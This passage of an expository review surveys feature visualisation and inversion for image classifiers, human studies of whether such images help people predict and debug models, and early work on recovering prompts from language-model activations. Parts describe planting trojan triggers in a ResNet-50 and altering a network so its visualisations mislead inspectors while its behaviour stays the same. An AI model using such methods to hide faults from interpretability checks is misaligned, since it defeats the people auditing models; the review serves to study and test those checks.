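*Feature Visualization* groups the remedies into three families. The first penalises fine detail, as Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness rule does. The second randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the feature after these small changes survive. The third uses a model that has learned what photographs look like, which gives the most realistic images but has the same drawback as the diffusion decoders used for inversion.

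Olah and colleagues also described the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and rescaled them so that the search wouldn't favour the fine ones. This leaves the highest point where it was but can change which of many local peaks the search reaches. Their images took 2,560 steps, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees.

This recipe works less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, made optimised images for the 1,000 labels of a Vision Transformer and found far more fine detail in them than in ImageNet photographs. Their method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Writing $\mathcal{F}$ for the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves, MACO builds the image as

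$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big),\qquad r=\mathbb{E}\,|\mathcal{F}(x')|,$$

where the average runs over real photographs $x'$. The magnitudes $r$ stay fixed and the search adjusts only the phases $\varphi$. Fel and colleagues chose this split because people recognise objects mainly from phase. The only other aids are random crops and a little added noise.

These constraints lower the activation. In one test on a transformer, MACO's images scored 5.05 for their label. The score rose to 8.18 without the random crops, and to 11.7 without the added noise as well, but the images moved further from real photographs, from 618 to 680 to 707 on the researchers' measure of distance. The legible image is therefore a compromise between exciting the feature and looking like a photograph, and the researcher chooses the balance. Fel and colleagues themselves warn that a realistic image is not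 necessarily a good explanation, and that revealing a spurious cue may require an image unlike natural ones.

*VITAL* searches for an image whose activations, channel by channel in several layers, have the same distribution as those of 50 reference images, instead of maximising an activation. The references are random photographs of the class when the target is a label, or the patches of photographs that excite the feature most when the target is an inner channel. Suppose a channel's values at four positions are 3, 0, 1 and 2 for the new image, and the references' values, sorted and averaged, are 0, 2, 4 and 6. Pairing smallest with smallest and largest with largest gives targets of 6, 0, 2 and 4 at the four positions. The loss is the average squared difference, here 3.5. This loss discourages repeating a dog's ear all over the image, because that would produce too many high values.

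ResNet50 gave the intended label to 99.9% of VITAL's images, 29% of MACO's and 21% of those made with the 2017 recipe. MACO's low score is hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' results, in which six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made from a related network. The two teams used different image sizes, among other things, so such scores may depend as much on settings as on methods.

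Another of VITAL's tests compared the responses of 90 inner neurons of ResNet50 to generated images with their responses to the 50 photographs that excited each neuron most. A score of 0.5 would mean that a generated image excited the neuron more than one of those photographs half the time. VITAL scored 0.56, the 2017 recipe 0.31 and MACO 0.26, so images from the two maximising methods usually excited a neuron less than its top photographs did.

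VITAL makes its images realistic by matching the activations of real photographs, so if most photographs of wolves contain snow, the image will too, whether or not the network uses snow to recognise wolves. Olah and colleagues had preferred optimisation because it separates causes from correlates, and matching photographs loses that advantage. To address this, VITAL weights each activation by an attribution score for its influence on the target when visualising inner channels. The researchers also tried the weighting on labels. For one kind of mushroom, the weighted image showed only the cap and the colour of its spores, while the unweighted one showed the whole mushroom. With the weighting, the image also depends on the attribution method.

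### Comparing the routes through the network

An optimised image is supposed to explain how a network processes photographs, so it should activate roughly the same units as photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* on Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), using images made with the 2017 recipe. They optimised units in the last layer because each corresponds to one label, so it is clear what it should respond to. They picked ten labels at random, made ten optimised images for each, and compared them with photographs that the network had classified correctly.

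For each of the network's 138 layers and sub-layers, they ranked the activations for each image by size and measured how well the rankings of two images agreed. This is Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$ below. They made three comparisons: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with an optimised image of the same class. They then rescaled the third result using the other two,

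$$s=\frac{\rho_{\text{optimised}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{different}}},$$

so that 1 means as similar as two cat photographs and 0 means as similar as a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph. If the three correlations in some layer were 0.22 for the optimised image, 0.30 for the same class and 0.20 for different classes, $s$ would be 0.2. Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers used a sample.

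Through the first two thirds of the network, $s$ was close to 0, meaning the optimised image of a cat was about as similar to cat photographs as a picture of a pizza would be. The similarity increased in the last third. This is only mildly reassuring, because the image was optimised for a unit in the last layer, so some agreement near the end was to be expected. Two other measures of similarity gave the same results.

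Optimised images look odd, and a network might process any odd image in an unusual way. To test this objection, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with two other sets of photographs, a newer version of ImageNet and a set containing only objects outside ImageNet's classes. The network still processed two photographs of the same class from these sets much more similarly than it processed an optimised image and a photograph, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of data set therefore doesn't explain the gap, although the researchers note that optimised images may be stranger than either set.

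The check is persuasive evidence that these images don't record normal processing, but it may overstate the difference. The largest layer contributed 802,816 values per image, one for each channel at each position. If an optimised image activates the channel for whiskers in the top left and a photograph activates it in the centre, the rankings disagree. Photographs of the same class also differ in layout, and the baseline allows for this, but optimised images often repeat a motif across the whole frame, so their layout may differ more. Averaging each channel over positions before comparing would show how much of the gap comes from layout. The experiment also covers only one network and units in its last layer, where the optimised images are meant to show whole objects.

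An optimised image could pass the check and still mislead viewers. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained only on photographs of cows on grass. The network would process a realistic optimised image of a cow on grass along the normal route, so the image would pass, but a viewer would conclude that the unit detects cows. Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images mislead viewers while its behaviour on photographs stays almost the same.

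### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better search could solve the problem, and proved theorems about an ideal search. They assume an observer who knows which inputs give a feature's lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are. The observer may use any rule to turn these facts into a prediction for every other input. They consider three standards of understanding: predicting the activation exactly, predicting it within a chosen error, and predicting only whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

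Suppose a feature depends only on the strength of a grainy texture in the picture, measured from 0 to 10. Ordinary photographs fall between 1 and 9, and only artificial images reach the ends of the scale. Here are two possible features.

| Grain | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of P | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Activation of Q | 0 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

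P and Q are both least active at 0 and most active at 10, so a perfect search returns the same grainy image for each. A viewer would say both detect grain. This is true of P, but on ordinary photographs Q's activation falls as the grain increases.

The observer must make the same prediction for both features. At grain 1, the best single guess is 5, which is wrong by 4 either way. The observer can't even tell whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum, since it is nearer the maximum for Q but not for P. If Q's sharp turns were closer to the ends, the unavoidable error would approach 5, half the distance between the minimum and maximum. Always guessing the midpoint guarantees an error no larger than that. According to the first theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error for a general neural network, because for any feature there is another with the same extremes on which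 the rule is wrong by at least this much.

Knowing more about the feature in advance helps less than one might expect. In the table, "no" means that no rule works for every function of that kind.

| What the observer knows about the feature | Can predict its activation? | Can tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is part of a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
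| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a straight-line function of several inputs | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A limit on steepness rules out features like Q, which climbs nine units between grain 9 and grain 10. If the observer knew that the activation never changes by more than one unit per unit of grain, only P would fit. A limit of two would be too loose, because the feature could then stay at 0 until grain 5 and climb to 10 afterwards, or climb to 10 by grain 5 and stay there. Ordinary classifiers are far from meeting a tight limit, since tiny changes to the pixels can change their scores greatly.

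The failure for straight-line functions of several inputs is more surprising. Let $s$ be the amount of snow and $t$ the amount of fur, both between 0 and 1, and compare

$$0.9s-0.1t+0.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1s-0.9t+0.9.$$

Suppose two features are both lowest, at 0, with fur and no snow, and highest, at 1, with snow and no fur. The first mainly detects snow and the second mainly detects the absence of fur, so on a picture with plenty of both, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Because the inputs are bounded, a search for the most exciting image ends at their extreme values, which show whether each input raises or lowers the feature's output but not by how much. Geirhos and colleagues note that penalising the image during the search could recover this missing information for functions of this kind. The priors that make images legible might therefore also make them more informative,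 at least for very simple features.

These results concern the worst case. A rule fails if it errs badly on even one feature, and its error is measured at the single worst input, even one that no camera would produce. Geirhos and colleagues describe this measure as mainly a convenience, but it matters because two functions can differ greatly at one input and still be close on average. The theorems also allow a rule to work well for many features, so they don't contradict studies in which people predicted some features better than chance. We still lack a way to know beforehand whether a rule will work well for a given feature. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for training to produce, but how often it does so is an open question.

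### Photographs, simpler features and newer methods

The oldest way to address this question is to show real photographs next to the optimised images. For one GoogLeNet neuron, the optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once, with a penalty for resembling one another. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur texture instead. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

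Geirhos and colleagues recommend this combination too. Photographs that excite a feature strongly pass the route check because they are photographs. The theorems still apply if the observer sees only those photographs, because two features can share their ten highest peaks and differ everywhere else. Photographs from the middle of the range are more useful for learning about ordinary behaviour, and a few with grain between 2 and 8 would separate P from Q. Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues found that low-activating photographs helped their evaluator more than decoded edits did. But if snow and wolves always appear together, photographs can't separate their effects, and the researcher has to change one without the other.

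Another reply is to train networks whose features are simpler. The theorems suggest that features closer to linear should be easier to read, and Geirhos and colleagues looked for signs of this in 84 units of Inception-V1. For each unit, they started the search from photographs that already excited it and measured how much the direction of steepest increase turned between steps. In a linear function it wouldn't turn at all. Units for which it turned less at the start of the search tended to have higher readability scores from an earlier human study, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The relation was weaker over the whole search, and a second measure of linearity had almost no correlation with readability (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and they didn't train any network to have more linear features, so it remains unknown whether that would help or how much accuracy would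 be lost.

Newer methods may already avoid the problem, but neither MACO nor VITAL includes the route check among its main scores, although Fel and colleagues cite the work it comes from. VITAL would probably do better on it than the 2017 recipe, since it makes the activations in several layers resemble those of photographs. Its score might still not be high, because VITAL's loss ignores where in the image a channel is active, while the check takes location into account. A high score would also mean less for VITAL, because it optimises something close to what the check measures, and the example of the cow on grass applies especially to it.

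### Which objections also apply to inversion

The theorems about extremes don't apply to an inverse image, because it comes from an ordinary photograph and not from a maximum. But inverting a photograph with grain 3 gives no information about how the feature behaves at grain 7, so a single inverse image is no better evidence for the response claim than an optimised one.

Inversion has the same noise problem as optimising an image to excite a feature, since both searches need a prior to return anything legible. Fel and colleagues also used MACO for inversion, searching for an image that matches a photograph's activations in the second-to-last layer of a Vision Transformer. MACO's fixed magnitudes then add content unrelated to the photograph. A picture of fog has much less fine detail than a picture of gravel, but their inverse images must contain the same amount, the average for ImageNet.

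The route check can be adapted to inversion and made stricter, because each inverse image can be compared with a particular photograph rather than with a class. If the two match exactly at the inverted layer, they match at every later one, so only the earlier layers can differ. A difference there would mean that the inverse image reached the same representation through different edges, textures and parts. That wouldn't weaken the image as evidence of what the inverted layer retained, but it would count against reading the image as a picture of how the network arrived at that layer.

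## Do feature images help people predict and debug a model?

Feature images help with debugging only if a developer can use them to form a correct idea of what the network responds to and notice when it relies on something it shouldn't, such as the snow behind a wolf. Since 2020 several groups have tested parts of this on human participants. In most of their studies, people see optimised images, or the photographs that activate a feature most strongly, and predict how a single unit of the network will respond. A few test the harder question of whether people can find a fault in the whole model.

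### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the task that most later studies adapted. Participants see nine reference images that strongly excite a channel of GoogLeNet and nine that excite it least. They also see two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and pick the one that excites the channel more. If the nine strongly exciting images show patches of grey fur, a participant would pick a husky over a teapot, without needing to know what a channel is.

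Ten people took part in the first experiment. Without reference images, they scored close to 50%, which is chance level. They scored 82% with images optimised using the 2017 method and 92% with ordinary photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

These scores are easy to overrate, because the scale starts at 50. One way to read them is to suppose that a participant either knows the answer or flips a coin. Someone who knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions then scores

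$$s=k+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-k),\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=2s-1.$$

By this estimate, a score of 92% means knowing 84% of the answers, 82% means knowing 64%, and 60% means knowing only 20%. This is a rough guide because people have hunches too. Luck also matters a lot for individuals. On an 18-question test, about one in eight people who guessed every answer would get 12 or more right, a score of at least 67%.

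In a second experiment, 23 people scored 91% with photographs and 72% with optimised images. With only one reference image, which excited the channel, their scores fell to 73% and about 65%, so the extra images helped more when they were photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. Scores also did not differ significantly between channels the researchers picked at random and channels they picked for looking especially readable, which eases the worry that published images are a flattering selection.

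Borowski and colleagues had meant the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they won. One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the questions also consist of photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that natural questions are the right ones because people want explanations of how networks behave on natural inputs. The imaginary features P and Q from the discussion of maxima suggest another reason why photographs might win. A grainy optimised image would lead a participant to expect both features to prefer the grainier photograph, which is wrong for Q. The photographs that excite Q most have little grain, so they would point the participant to the right answer. Nobody knows how many real channels resemble Q.

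### Harder questions and larger networks

The questions in that study were as easy as the researchers could make them, so the scores approximate an upper limit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, made the questions harder and tried newer networks. They ran the task online, testing about 84 randomly chosen units in each of nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Thirty people answered questions about each unit. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses and kept the 76,000 that passed their checks for attention and repeat participation.

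Larger networks were no easier to read, although there were reasons to hope they would be. A network with more units can give each feature its own unit, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every network. They scored lower on ConvNeXt and the Vision Transformer than on GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison, and a ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images was no easier to read than one trained on about a million. People scored lower with optimised images than with photographs on every network, and scores with optimised images tended to fall as the networks' accuracy rose.

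Optimised images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people noticeably more than those from the ordinary version, but far less than photographs did. The improvement fits the earlier finding that inverting adversarially trained networks produces clearer pictures.

For two of the networks, the researchers then replaced the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. These are still extreme, since only about 12,000 photographs in a collection of 1.2 million would excite the unit more. Even this small change lowered the scores for optimised images almost to 50%. The scores for photographs also dropped sharply, and they dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. People did not reliably read the same units well in the easy and harder versions.

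The harder questions would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the top of its range and to something else lower down. The researchers looked for separate clusters of activations and found a single smooth distribution, which makes this less likely. But a mixture can still produce a smooth distribution, as with the neuron that responds to cats and cars.

This is the strongest human evidence against interpreting a feature from its extremes. When a developer wants to know why the network labelled one photograph "wolf", the relevant channels may have activations on that photograph far below their maximum. The study's main limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it tested only single units. Directions or dictionary entries could be more readable, but testing them on people is expensive. The researchers estimated that covering the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet alone would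 cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could build automated judges, and Gu and colleagues' use of a language model to judge sparse autoencoder features is one example.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a picture

People can choose correctly between two photographs without knowing which part of the photograph matters. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, a participant who thinks it responds to whole dogs will usually get the right answer. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore asked people to predict the effect of covering part of an image. They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. The square lowered the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible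 in the other. Participants had to say which copy still excited the channel more.

This directly tests Olah and colleagues' argument for optimisation, that it separates causes from correlates. If they are right, people who see optimised images should do better than people who see photographs, because eyes and dogs appear together in photographs.

Fifty online participants saw each type of reference image and answered 18 questions. The group with no reference images scored 60%. The group with optimised images scored 67%, and the groups with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the important patch scored 66% or 67%. The only significant difference was between having images and having none. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so carelessness can't explain the low scores.

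Much of the 60% seems to come from common sense about pictures. A rule that always picks the copy in which the main object is still visible scored 63%, as did a rule that picks the copy whose square hides the less varied region. With the optimised images, people beat these rules, which ignore the network, by about four points. Under the coin-flip model, people went from knowing 20% of the answers to 34%.

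Photographs lost the lead they had in the easier task. Perhaps a photograph's background helps people match it to another photograph but doesn't help them find the important patch. That would partly support the argument for optimisation, but not enough to make its images the better choice. The results also varied widely between channels. People did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but scored near chance or a little above it on most others. The squares were all the same size, so they could not isolate a small detail such as an eye.

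Developers of newer visualisation methods have since used the same task. Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 174 people, after excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each person answered 57 questions covering 19 labels and three networks, and saw either MACO images, images made by the 2017 recipe, or no images. MACO images without the transparency mask, which fades out the parts of the image that mattered little, raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.92 compared with no images, making the odds 2.5 times as high. A person who would get 60% right without images would get 79% right with them. The 2017 recipe multiplied the odds by only about 1.3, which was not statistically significant.

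This result is more encouraging than the 2021 study's, but the units in this test were output labels, such as "broccoli" and "hot dog". Anyone who recognises broccoli in a MACO image can choose the photograph in which the broccoli is still visible, and a developer already knows the name of an output unit without any image. A group given only the word "broccoli" would show how much the images add. The study also had no group that saw photographs, so it can't show whether MACO beats that baseline, which earlier methods had failed to beat.

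A pilot for this study, with 42 people, shows how much scores depend on the test's design. Fel and colleagues first placed the less harmful square as the 2021 study had, where it raised the activation most. It often landed on the background, and even people in the control condition averaged 83% correct. The researchers then made the task harder by moving the squares onto other objects or other parts of the same object. People can therefore score 83% in such a test without learning anything from the images.

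*VITAL* used this kind of test with 42 people on ResNet50. For nine inner neurons, people gave 120 right answers out of 126 (95%) with VITAL's images, 112 (89%) with MACO's and 110 (87%) with the 2017 recipe's. Even if every answer were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as VITAL's eight-answer lead over MACO about 6% of the time. The comparison has no scores for people who saw photographs or no images, and given the MACO pilot, one would want both before concluding that any of the three methods told people much.

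A larger study in the same paper asked 58 people to rate and describe images. When they rated how well an image matched a word for its label, VITAL received far more high ratings than the other methods. Their own descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the right label. These are good reasons to think VITAL's images are easier to recognise. For inner neurons, participants rated how well an image matched the photographs that excite the neuron most. But VITAL builds its images to match the activations of such photographs, so we would expect a high rating whether or not the image shows what drives the neuron.

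Ratings may also measure something different from understanding. In the 2020 study, people disagreed widely about whether the optimised images seemed intuitive, and their average rating was neutral, but the images helped them answer well above chance.

### Suggesting a fault to look for

Predicting one unit's behavior helps with debugging only if it leads to a fault. An image can help without proving anything, by giving a developer an idea they would not otherwise have had. In VITAL, for example, the images for the ResNet50 neurons most relevant to "pineapple" showed collections of fruit. VITAL suggests that the network learned this from training photographs in which pineapples lie among other fruit, but it does not test the idea by running the network on pineapples alone.

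Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, built Barlow, a more systematic way to reach such hypotheses. Suppose a developer wants to know why a network often fails to recognise purses. Barlow runs all the purse photographs through a second network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and records the features in its next-to-last layer. It picks the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the first network got a photograph wrong, then fits a shallow decision tree that splits the photographs into groups with high and low error rates. For the feature behind the split, the developer sees the six photographs that activate it most, heatmaps showing where it activates, and versions of the photographs altered to activate it more strongly.

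For purses, the images suggested that the feature was a buckle. The network got 31% of all purses wrong, but 42% of those in which this feature was weak, and that group contained 64% of the errors. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% on the remaining purses. The error rate was 25 points higher for monasteries without greenery and 10 points higher for one-piece swimsuits without water in the picture.

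Singla and colleagues tested the images on crowd workers and on engineers who build vision systems. They report that the visualisations helped people understand the features and that the findings can help engineers debug. This is direct evidence that feature images can help developers form useful hypotheses. But the search relies mostly on labelled errors, and people use the images to name a group of photographs that the decision tree has already found.

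The features also come from a different network than the one being inspected. The researchers note that these features describe the data and are not necessarily part of the inspected network's representation. Purses without buckles may be harder to recognise for another reason, such as being soft and shapeless. To find out whether the network relies on the buckle, the developer would have to remove it from photographs and change nothing else.

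### Confirming a fault that the developer suspects

Checking a suspected fault, such as a model's reliance on snow, should be the easiest use of an explanation, because the developer already knows what to look for. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tested this use with attribution maps on a classifier with a known fault. Its training photographs showed every bird against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. On pictures of sky or bamboo with no animals, the classifier predicted the animal that had appeared with that background 97% of the time, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

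Participants then saw attribution maps and rated, from "definitely not" to "definitely", whether they would recommend the model. They rated a normal model appropriately and clearly rejected models with other kinds of bugs. Their ratings of the model that used the background varied more, and they did not convincingly reject it. The paper suggests that a map may reveal a spurious cue without leading viewers to a reliable decision.

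The 97% result is more informative than any of the maps, and it required no explanation method. A developer who suspects snow can run the same kind of test with photographs of empty snowfields, or paste wolves onto grass and see whether the label changes. Feature images are worth using for confirmation only if they add something to such tests, and none of these studies measures whether they do.

Images can also suggest a fault that the model doesn't have. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found that attribution methods sometimes indicated reliance on a spurious cue in models that did not rely on it. Inverse images can mislead in the same way, but for a different reason. The two wolf classifiers share their early layers, so they give the same picture with snow in it, although only one of them uses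 the snow.

Attribution tools often miss a model's fault even when they are given an input that triggers it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks to give a wrong label whenever a small patch, such as a smiley face, appeared in the picture. They gave 16 attribution tools pictures containing the patch and measured how well each tool's attribution map lined up with it. Most of the tools struggled to beat an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

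### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

The safety argument for feature images relies most on their use in finding unsuspected faults, because a fault that someone already suspects can be tested directly. To test whether explanations reveal such faults, Adebayo and colleagues added known cues to training data, producing models that verifiably relied on them. They assessed three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, measures of how sensitive a model is to a chosen concept, and lists of the training examples that mattered most. These were ineffective when the user did not know which cue to look for, particularly when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

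*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations on the same problem. It is more hopeful, at least in its subtitle, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. Adebayo and colleagues tested neither optimised nor inverse images, so their result is a warning about these images only by analogy. The warning still seems fair, because a picture of a blurred background looks much like a picture of an ordinary one, whichever method produced it.

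Casper and colleagues come closest to testing whether synthesised images can reveal unsuspected faults. They planted 12 faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50 by altering its training data. For the patch and style faults, they altered one photograph in 3,000 for each fault. For the natural-object faults, they changed the label of about one in 1,500. They chose triggers that the public would easily recognise. Because the researchers know each trigger, they can check whether a person's interpretation is right, which is impossible with a fault that arose by itself.

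| Type of fault | Example | How often the trigger produced the wrong label, across the four faults of each type |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the picture | A smiley face makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| A texture applied to the whole picture | Elephant skin makes any picture "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| A natural object in the scene | A fork makes any picture a "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

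Of these faults, the natural objects most resemble a spurious cue like snow behind a wolf, and they are also the weakest. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans as particularly strong associations, so a spurious cue that a network picked up by itself might be even weaker and harder to bring out in an image.

The researchers tested seven existing methods of synthesising images that produce the wrong label, and judged them by how much the images helped people identify the trigger. Four were versions of activation maximisation, applied either to the label's own score or to inner neurons that raise it. The method that did best on average over the 12 faults instead uses an image generator to produce patches that make the network err in many settings. Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools achieve more than attribution tools with less input, since they don't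 need a picture containing the trigger, but that they leave much room for improvement. They then developed two variants of the best method, one of which looks for combinations of real photographs that fool the network.

They preferred photographs in that variant because people often find synthesised images hard to describe, a problem that applies to all such images. Even when an image clearly shows a fork, the network may be reacting to some pattern in it that a viewer doesn't notice, so further tests are needed to establish that forks cause the error.

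The experiment also applied the tools to the label that the trigger produces, such as "cicada" for the fork, so the person already knew where the fault was. An inspector of a 1,000-label classifier without that knowledge would have to look at images for every label. At the experiment's ten images per label, that is 10,000 images, most of them showing nothing wrong. Eight of the 12 triggers worked on any picture. The other four worked only on one kind of source picture. For example, a green star makes the model label wallets as orangutans.

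For those four, every method except activation maximisation also started from pictures of the right kind. Without that information, an inspector would have nearly a million ordered pairs of labels to check.

Casper and colleagues also give the best argument for synthesising images. A tool that explains how a network handles existing photographs can only reveal faults that those photographs trigger, and a developer can find those faults without the tool by checking which photographs the network gets wrong. If a smiley face triggers a fault but appears in no test photograph, an attribution map will not show it, but a search that builds its own images might.

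### Tests of inverse images

That argument counts against inverse images, because each one starts from a photograph somebody already has. Inverting the wolf photograph can show that a layer kept information about the snow, but inverting ordinary photographs will not produce a smiley face that none of them contains.

None of the studies of prediction or debugging described here showed people inverse images. Fel and colleagues also used MACO for inversion, but their participants saw only images optimised for labels. Gu and colleagues decoded the edited state of individual photographs, and those images gave small gains in most of their tests, but the judge was a language model. The closest evidence from people is Feather and colleagues' finding that participants often could not recognise the metamers of a network's late stages, but that experiment did not ask them to predict what the network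 would do.

A test of inverse images would also need to compare them with the original photographs, since someone predicting the effect of covering the snow may do just as well with the photograph alone. The more closely an inverse image resembles its original, the less it can add, so its value for prediction would have to come from the differences, such as a stop sign that changes colour. So far, researchers have drawn conclusions from those differences themselves without measuring whether other people can do so reliably.

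## Do the same limits hold when a language model's activations are turned into text?

A language model also computes long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, and researchers have several ways of turning them into text. The model splits its prompt into tokens and starts with a list of numbers for each one, called the token's embedding. Its layers update these lists, and each list can draw on the tokens before it. The list at one token and one layer is a representation, though papers on language models usually call it an activation. The model uses the final list at the last token to score every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine its decision, which is the choice of the next token. The decision margin is the difference between the top two scores.

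### Different prompts give different representations

A deep layer of an image classifier gives many photographs the same representation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that standard language models almost never do this with prompts. If $s$ and $s'$ are two different prompts, $\theta$ the model's weights and $r$ the final representation at the last token, then

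$$s\neq s'\;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta)\neq r(s';\theta).$$

This holds with probability one if the weights start as random draws from a continuous distribution, training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, and the model uses only smooth functions.

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their representations as a function of the weights. Because every step of the computation is smooth in a strong sense, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, which a random draw of weights has zero probability of hitting. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ at an early token, for example, the weights can be set so that the last position copies information from that token. A training step can't map a region with volume into a set with none, so training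 doesn't make the two representations identical either.

The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same representation. Two prompts can still share a representation if someone deliberately designs the model that way, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Rounding the weights can also break the guarantee.

Like those in an image classifier, the individual operations in a language model merge inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that such models are invertible only if their inputs are restricted. If a search can use any input, one that gives nearly the same output may not resemble the original. Prompts are a restricted set because they consist of whole tokens. For example, the rule $y=a+\sqrt{2}\,b$ gives the same $y$ for many pairs if $a$ and $b$ can be any numbers, but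 a different $y$ for every pair of whole numbers. Some of these values are close, since (17, 0) gives 17 and (0, 12) gives about 16.97. The exact value of $y$ is enough to identify the pair, but a later step that rounds to the nearest whole number gives 17 for both.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt. Each representation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so SIPIT tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the observed representation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. It needs the representations at every position of a layer. Recovering the prompt from the last position alone is possible in principle, but the researchers leave an efficient method for that to future work.

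The theorem implies that recovering text from a language model's activations doesn't show which parts of the input influenced its decision. Suppose a model reads a job application and answers "reject". The representation behind that answer determines the applicant's name, their address and the position of every comma, so recovering the name doesn't show that it influenced the answer. The theorem holds even for a model with random weights that has learned nothing. As with images, only an intervention can show whether the name influenced the answer.

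So each layer retains nearly every property of the prompt, and showing that a layer retains a particular one no longer distinguishes it from other layers. Layers can still differ in how prominent a property is and how easily a decoder of limited power can read it.

### Sampling prompts with similar representations

One way to measure prominence is to ask what a prompt has in common with others whose representations lie nearby. *InversionView* (2024) did this with a trained decoder on language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, extended the method. Given a representation $\hat z$, they define a distribution over prompts $x$,

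$$P(x;\hat z)\propto k\!\left(\frac{d(z(x),\hat z)}{\epsilon}\right),$$

where $z(x)$ is the representation of $x$, $d$ is a distance, and $k$ falls off as the distance grows beyond the scale $\epsilon$. For "John is a doctor", the distribution might favour "Mary is a doctor" over "John hates apples", which would suggest that the representation encodes the profession more prominently than the name.

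Random prompts almost never produce a representation close to $\hat z$, so Luo and colleagues train a generator to propose good candidates. They fine-tune GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on prompts for one task, freeze it, and add layers that feed in the representation. They add noise to the representations during training because otherwise the generator memorises which prompt each one came from. Running the target model on a sample shows whether its representation is close to $\hat z$, a check that a description in words doesn't allow. They tested the generator on 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, which are components that copy information from earlier tokens. On average, 3.5% of samples fell outside the permitted distance, compared with 10.2% for InversionView. For the worst head, the figures were 31.7% and 60.5%.

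A person then guesses what the samples share and writes it as a function $f$, such as "the profession mentioned". The feature consistency rate is the probability that a sampled prompt agrees with the original on $f$:

$$\mathrm{FCR}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(x;\hat z)}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)=f(\hat x)\big].$$

If nine out of ten prompts sampled near "John is a doctor" concern doctors, the rate at that prompt is 0.9. The rate needs a baseline, because any property shared by every prompt in the task will have a rate of 1 even for a head that carries no information. This doesn't matter much in the first experiment because the names vary enough. Its prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary".

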